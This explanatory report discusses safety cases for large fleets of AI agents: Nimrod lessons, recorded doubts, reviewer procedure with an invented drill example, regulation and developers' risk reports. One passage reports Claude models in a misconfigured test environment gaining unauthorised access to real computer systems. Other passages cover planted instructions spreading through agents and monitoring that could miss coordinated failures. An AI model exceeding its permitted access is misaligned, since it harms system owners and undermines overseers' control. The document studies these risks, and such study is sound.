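Charles Haddon-Cave published his inquiry's findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only even odds of another 30 years without a failure if the first 30 are the only evidence. The Nimrod was also ageing, had a history of fuel leaks and was flying more demanding missions.

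Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the manufacturers wrote the Nimrod safety case without the crews and engineers who used the aircraft, few of whom knew the safety case existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, about 40% of the identified risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. More generally, he criticised those who wrote military safety cases for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and for arguing that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. Auditors tended to check that people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

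Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, in a shorter form written by the organisation that runs the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases". According to his 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, the defence ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. But Feakins and colleagues list the ministry among the authorities that have rejected risk cases.

Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, objects to setting out to argue that a system is safe, because people who do this tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest (confirmation bias). She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to build safety into the design instead of arguing for it afterwards. She has also pointed out that supporters of safety cases offer little evidence that these work better than other forms of regulation.

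AI developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. In their 2026 critique of frontier AI safety cases, Feakins and colleagues argue that the experience of those industries doesn't support developers who leave out the industries' methods, such as hazard analysis throughout development. The same objection would apply to a fleet operator that copied the diagrams in this method and skipped the tests.

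### Recorded doubts and independent challenge

Supporters of safety cases have answered the charge of confirmation bias by making doubt part of the document. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each one with its rationale, its assumptions and its potential impact. The authors of a case should also record why they dismissed a doubt, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. The example company's list might include these:

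| Doubt | Claim at risk | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The release trials never included the end of a financial year | Update | A trial with the test cell's clock set to that date |
| One team ran every attack exercise | Intrusion | An exercise by a second team with different methods |
| The reviewers had guessed when the drill would happen | Supervision | A drill on a date that only one manager knows |
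| The stop drills used a lightly loaded network | Stopping | A drill at the busiest hour |

Authors can pad a list of doubts with weak ones that they refute easily, which makes the case look stronger than it is. The company therefore needs someone who didn't write the case, and who won't lose a bonus if the release is late, to add doubts and decide whether the answers are good enough. Haddon-Cave, describing traps identified by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, writes that the skill of challenging assumptions is too often missing.

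### Confidence in the argument itself

A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper suggests a cautious way to include this doubt, which is to assume that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. Suppose the company calculates a 0.5% yearly chance of a mass wrong action and is 95% confident in the assumptions behind that figure. The cautious total is:

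5% + 95% × 0.5% ≈ 5.5%

This is more than five times the company's limit, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so more testing of the agents would barely change it. The company would do better to remove the argument's weakest assumption, for example by adding backups that still work if the monitoring fails.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the five claims, its confidence that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes methods in Assurance 2.0, a framework for writing safety cases, for carrying confidence from individual pieces of evidence up to the top claim. The framework also lets authors combine different arguments for the same claim so that it depends on fewer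 assumptions.

These percentages are judgements, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate them to give an impression of rigour. The company can make manipulation harder by asking several people for their figures separately, sharing the range internally and comparing earlier figures with what later happened. If a third of the claims rated at 95% turn out to be false, reviewers can discount later 95% ratings accordingly.

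### Whether safety cases make systems safer

No controlled study appears to have shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Such a study would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and organisations that write careful safety cases probably differ from others in many ways. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers had collected little hard evidence on whether even their standard methods for building and checking critical software worked. For instance, nobody was recording how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false.

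The Nimrod disaster can't settle the question either. It shows that a safety case can miss an obvious danger and give false reassurance, but it doesn't show how often safety cases prevent accidents, because prevented accidents don't lead to public inquiries.

An operator can collect some evidence of its own by recording every fault found and design change made through work on the safety case, and asking engineers which of these ordinary testing would have led to anyway. If a year of work on the case leads to no changes in the fleet, the operator is probably paying for paperwork that doesn't make the fleet safer.

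## Reviewing, approving and updating the case

Work on a safety case is more likely to lead to changes in the fleet if the independent reviewer can refuse to approve the case. The reviewer may work for the operator, a customer or a regulator.

### The reviewer's procedure

Barrett and colleagues turned their review of Google DeepMind's case into advice for later reviewers. Much of it fits a fleet, with some changes:

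1. Check the scope. The reviewer finds out which decision the case supports, which agents and tasks it covers, and when it expires. If the top claim has no limits or the dependency inventory is missing, the reviewer sends the case back without reading further.
2. Test the weakest claim first. The reviewer chooses it before seeing which claim the authors consider weakest, so that their opinion doesn't influence the choice.
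3. Ask for the raw drill results. A summary can leave out failed attempts, or average away the hour in which everything went wrong.
4. Record every doubt, and deal first with those that threaten the top claim.
5. Approve, approve with limits, or refuse.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until someone has either refuted each doubt about the claim or accepted that doubt as a remaining risk. Under this rule, one open doubt about the gateway blocks approval of the whole fleet.

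Barrett and colleagues also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe enough to deploy. Writing one forces the reviewer to look for a complete route to harm instead of collecting small complaints.

A full review is too slow to repeat for every weekly prompt change, so it makes sense to do one for the first approval and for each new model. For smaller changes, the reviewer can check only the claims that the change affects.

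### The verdict on the example fleet

Suppose the company asks for approval to run all 10,000 agents for a year. The reviewer judges the supervision claim the weakest, because 40 people have to supervise the whole fleet and the company hasn't yet built a program to hold back tasks during a surge.

In its summary of the drill, the company states that reviewers refused 90% of harmful requests. According to the raw log, the reviewers received 4,000 requests in an hour and took five hours to work through them. They refused all 24 harmful requests they reviewed in the first two hours, but approved 6 of the 35 they reviewed in the last three. Their judgement was good until they had spent hours on a long queue, so a smaller fleet would probably help more than extra training.

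With 1,500 agents in three cells, a surge in which 20% of tasks need help would produce 625 requests an hour, within the reviewers' capacity of 800. A fourth cell would raise requests to 833 an hour, above that limit. Keeping the fleet at three cells also gives staff more time to deal with other failures.

| | 10,000 agents | 1,500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour when 20% of tasks need help | 4,170 | 625 |
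| Time until a fault in every task involves more than 500 agents | 90 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Time until a planted instruction that works in 2% of tasks involves more than 500 agents | 75 minutes | 10 hours |

The company repeats the supervision drill at the lower rate on six nights, and the reviewers refuse all 60 harmful requests. The next table, based on invented results, gives the reviewer's verdict on each claim.

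| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Staff stopped 59 of 59 faulty trial releases in the first cell | Latent defects, and model changes that the vendor doesn't announce | Accept for changes that go through the stages |
| Outage | Agents paused safely when engineers switched off each component; a second host for the model took over in 25 minutes | A faulty model version would affect both hosts | Accept |
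| Supervision | Reviewers approved 6 of 59 harmful requests at the load of 10,000 agents, and none of 60 at the load of 1,500 | A surge in which more than a quarter of tasks need help | Refuse at 10,000 agents, accept at 1,500 |
| Intrusion | Testers who controlled the gateway got no harmful command past the separate second check | One team ran every attack | Accept if a second team repeats the attacks within three months |
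| Stopping | 100 automatic stops took at most two minutes each; the recovery program restored all 300 interrupted database changes | No tests on passwords or firewall rules; harm that nobody notices for weeks | Refuse at 10,000 agents, accept at 1,500 for the tested tasks |

The company needs about 100 successful stop drills to show that it meets its 1% limit on the chance of a mass wrong action. The cautious estimate put the chance of a shared fault in a year at 31%. If the automatic stop works in all 100 drills, the company can be 95% confident that it fails less than 3% of the time. This puts the chance of a mass wrong action in a year below about 0.9% (3% of 31%). That leaves very little margin, and it assumes the drills are independent and the monitoring detects the harm.

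The reviewer then writes a limited approval:

> The company may run 1,500 agents in three cells for six months. The agents may update libraries, repair tests and change databases that have tested backups. They may not replace passwords or change firewall rules.

Under this cap, fewer than two of the 40 reviewers would be busy on a normal day, so the company has a good reason to build and test the program that holds back tasks during a surge. If that program works, the stopping evidence would support about 7,000 agents, because a two-minute stop would still keep the worst fault below 500. More agents would require a faster stop or a delay before changes take effect.

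Reviewers would be right to refuse approval if the company withheld its raw logs, or if stopping its instances left databases half changed, because a smaller fleet wouldn't fix either problem.

### Who signs when several firms are involved

The model developer, the cloud host and the fleet operator are often different firms, and none can vouch for the others' systems, so each should sign the part of the safety case that covers the systems it controls.

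| Firm | What it signs for | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model version it serves, and how much notice it gives before a change | Known failures, changes to the servers that run the model, and incidents at other customers that could recur |
| Cloud host | The separation between cells, and its recovery times | Components that the cells share, planned maintenance, and its own critical suppliers |
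| Fleet operator | The top claim and the five fleet claims | Fleet size, raw drill results, near misses and the limits on the approval |

The operator signs the top claim because the operator decides how many agents run and can stop them, even where it doesn't govern every agent they interact with. The signer should be an executive with the authority to halt the fleet and the budget to repair it, rather than a release manager with a deadline.

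Developers and hosts will want to keep some information secret. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer should at least state that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

Firms can all sign the case without having agreed on what they will do together in an emergency. Mengesha points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that no single party has authority over AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. The paper proposes a public registry where each of them would file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger a response, what the organization would do and what resources it would use. The registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans.

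For example, a developer might plan to move customers to an older model as soon as it finds a dangerous fault, while the fleet operator's cells might reject any model that hasn't completed the rollout stages. Each plan is sensible alone, but together they would halt the fleet. The firms could discover this by exchanging plans, even without the registry, which is still only a proposal. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because they reduce flexibility, and suggests bonds that companies would lose if they failed to act.

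### Events that reopen the case

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment as a question for further research. For a fleet, at least four events should reopen the case before its expiry date:

- A new model version. The count of clean tasks returns to zero, and the company repeats the supervision drills and attack exercises.
- Growth beyond the cap. The company repeats the supervision drill and the stopping calculation at the new size.
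- A new shared dependency. The company adds it to the inventory, then tests what happens when it stops and when an attacker controls it.
- A near miss, such as a bad release that staff stop after it has led 400 agents to make harmful changes. The company retests the claim that almost failed and looks for the same cause elsewhere.

The company should decide in advance what happens to the fleet while the safety case is under review. A new model can wait in a test cell while the old one keeps working. After a near miss, the company may have to shrink the fleet until it understands the cause.

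### Dynamic safety cases and performance indicators

Some changes happen too gradually to count as events. For example, reviewers may approve requests a little more carelessly each month. A dynamic safety case, an idea Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015, deals with this by connecting its claims to data from the running system, so the operator can see when a claim is losing support.

Developers of automated vehicles use safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist less than once in a million kilometres. The SPI is the rate of those close passes. If it reaches one in a million kilometres, the claim is false even if no car has hit anyone, so the developer doesn't have to wait for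 a crash to find out.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes SPIs as a known way to monitor whether claims remain valid. It lists release, data collection and updating as planned additions to its process for writing safety arguments. The example fleet could start with one SPI for each claim.

| Claim | Indicator | Reopen the claim at |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Releases that cause recognisable harm only after leaving the first cell | 1 |
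| Outage | Longest time a cell takes to pause after losing its monitoring | More than 10 minutes |
| Supervision | Share of planted harmful requests that reviewers approve in a month | 5% |
| Intrusion | Harmful commands that the gateway allows and the second check blocks | 1 |
| Stopping | Slowest automatic stop in a drill | More than 2 minutes |

Average uptime would be a poor indicator because it can stay high while one cell runs unsupervised for hours. Missing data should count as a breach because a failed monitor can look the same as a system with no problems, as FirstEnergy's frozen alarms did in 2003. A program can compare the figures with the thresholds and flag a claim, but a person should decide whether to renew the approval. Automatic renewal could extend the approval after a long period without incidents, even though such a record provides little evidence about rare shared faults.

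### Rules for shared infrastructure

Regulators already oversee some systems on which many organisations depend. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Main duties | What they leave out for an AI fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI (United States) | Stock exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues | Test capacity, keep backups in a separate region, plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption, and report incidents to the SEC | Brokers' own order routers, like Knight's, and everything outside the securities markets |
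| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms; supervisors also oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical | Keep a register of technology suppliers, assess dependence on any one of them, test systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave a supplier | Any specific test of whether many AI instances fail together |
| Critical third parties regime (United Kingdom) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system | Map dependencies, test severe scenarios and report incidents to regulators and customers | Suppliers without a designation, and other industries |
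| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Developers of the most capable models that choose to sign its safety chapter | Assess severe risks such as loss of control, report serious incidents and keep a safety report on each model up to date | The operator's gateway, reviewers and stop controls |

The example company runs no exchange and develops no model, so it probably wouldn't be directly supervised under any of the four. DORA could still affect it through its customers. A European bank that relied on the agents would have to list the company in its register, put certain rights into the contract and plan how to manage without it. The bank might also ask whether its other suppliers use the same model.

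Regulation SCI also requires exchanges to include important members in their recovery tests, because a restored exchange is of little use if nobody can connect to it. The example company could copy this by inviting a few customers to its stop drills and checking whether those customers can repair urgent faults while the agents are paused.

### Regulators' responses to robotaxi failures

China responded to the Wuhan failure by limiting the growth of robotaxi services. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to another city. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation, but competitors continued to operate elsewhere. Regulators also told local governments to review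 their robotaxi programmes and improve monitoring.

Freezing growth is a reasonable first response when nobody knows whether other fleets have the same fault. It keeps the possible loss from growing and doesn't strand passengers who already depend on the service. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that China gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. But the cause of the failure was still undisclosed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the review had dealt with it.

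In August 2026 China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on July 1, 2027 (*China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, People's Daily Online, 2026). It will require manufacturers to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, including after deployment (*China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, China Daily). The United States had no federal safety law for driverless vehicles as of May 2026 (*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, Gioino, 2026).

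In California, two agencies shared the decision on expanding Waymo's service. On August 14, 2026, staff of the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers in more of Northern and Southern California. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a protest from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the San Francisco blackout and feared that Waymo's cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads. But the DMV had approved the expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout.

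The commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and communication with riders, and staff found that this answered their request. The decision contains no waiting times for remote help and no drill results. The DMV may have examined the blackout separately, but the commission's approval is not evidence that Waymo's supervision centre could handle another blackout. A fleet-level case would give both agencies the same supervision claim to check.

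### Risk reports from AI developers

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the catastrophic risks of its models rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", and cites recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026)). Misalignment here means that a model's internal processing pursues or permits something a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable.

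The report only partly covers the possibility of many instances failing together. It considers "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs and could therefore affect many copies. But it defines total risk as the sum of expected harm from all misaligned computations, and an expected value doesn't show whether the harm would come in many separate accidents or all at once.

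The report argues in part that a misaligned model would probably have to make several harmful attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one and staff could respond. This is plausible if the attempts are spread over weeks, but detecting the first attempt would help much less if thousands of copies acted within the same few minutes.

The report also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code from what it counts as misalignment risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the harm from recent incidents at OpenAI was mostly incidental. The exclusion is a large gap for a fleet because it leaves out most harm from bad updates.

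Anthropic has disclosed two examples of shared faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. In the other case, a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

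Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks has a similar gap. Barrett and colleagues note that it doesn't cover harm from mistakes or from interactions among many agents, although DeepMind discusses both elsewhere.

Outside review has found weaknesses in such reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. In its updated review, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on external review, but the trust that can request a review of the August report had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. The research institute GovAI values the reports for their transparency but cautions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still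 rely largely on self-reporting.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. METR has published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

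In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor working inside a model developer can examine how the developer tests and changes its model, which a fleet operator can't do from outside. This would help with the developer's part of a fleet-level case if the agreed scope included model updates and the servers that run the model. The operator's gateway, reviewers and stop controls would still need a separate assessor, preferably one who can attend unannounced drills and read the near-miss records between approvals.

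METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both reviews. OpenAI's other three assessors may reduce that risk if they examine some of the same systems with different methods.
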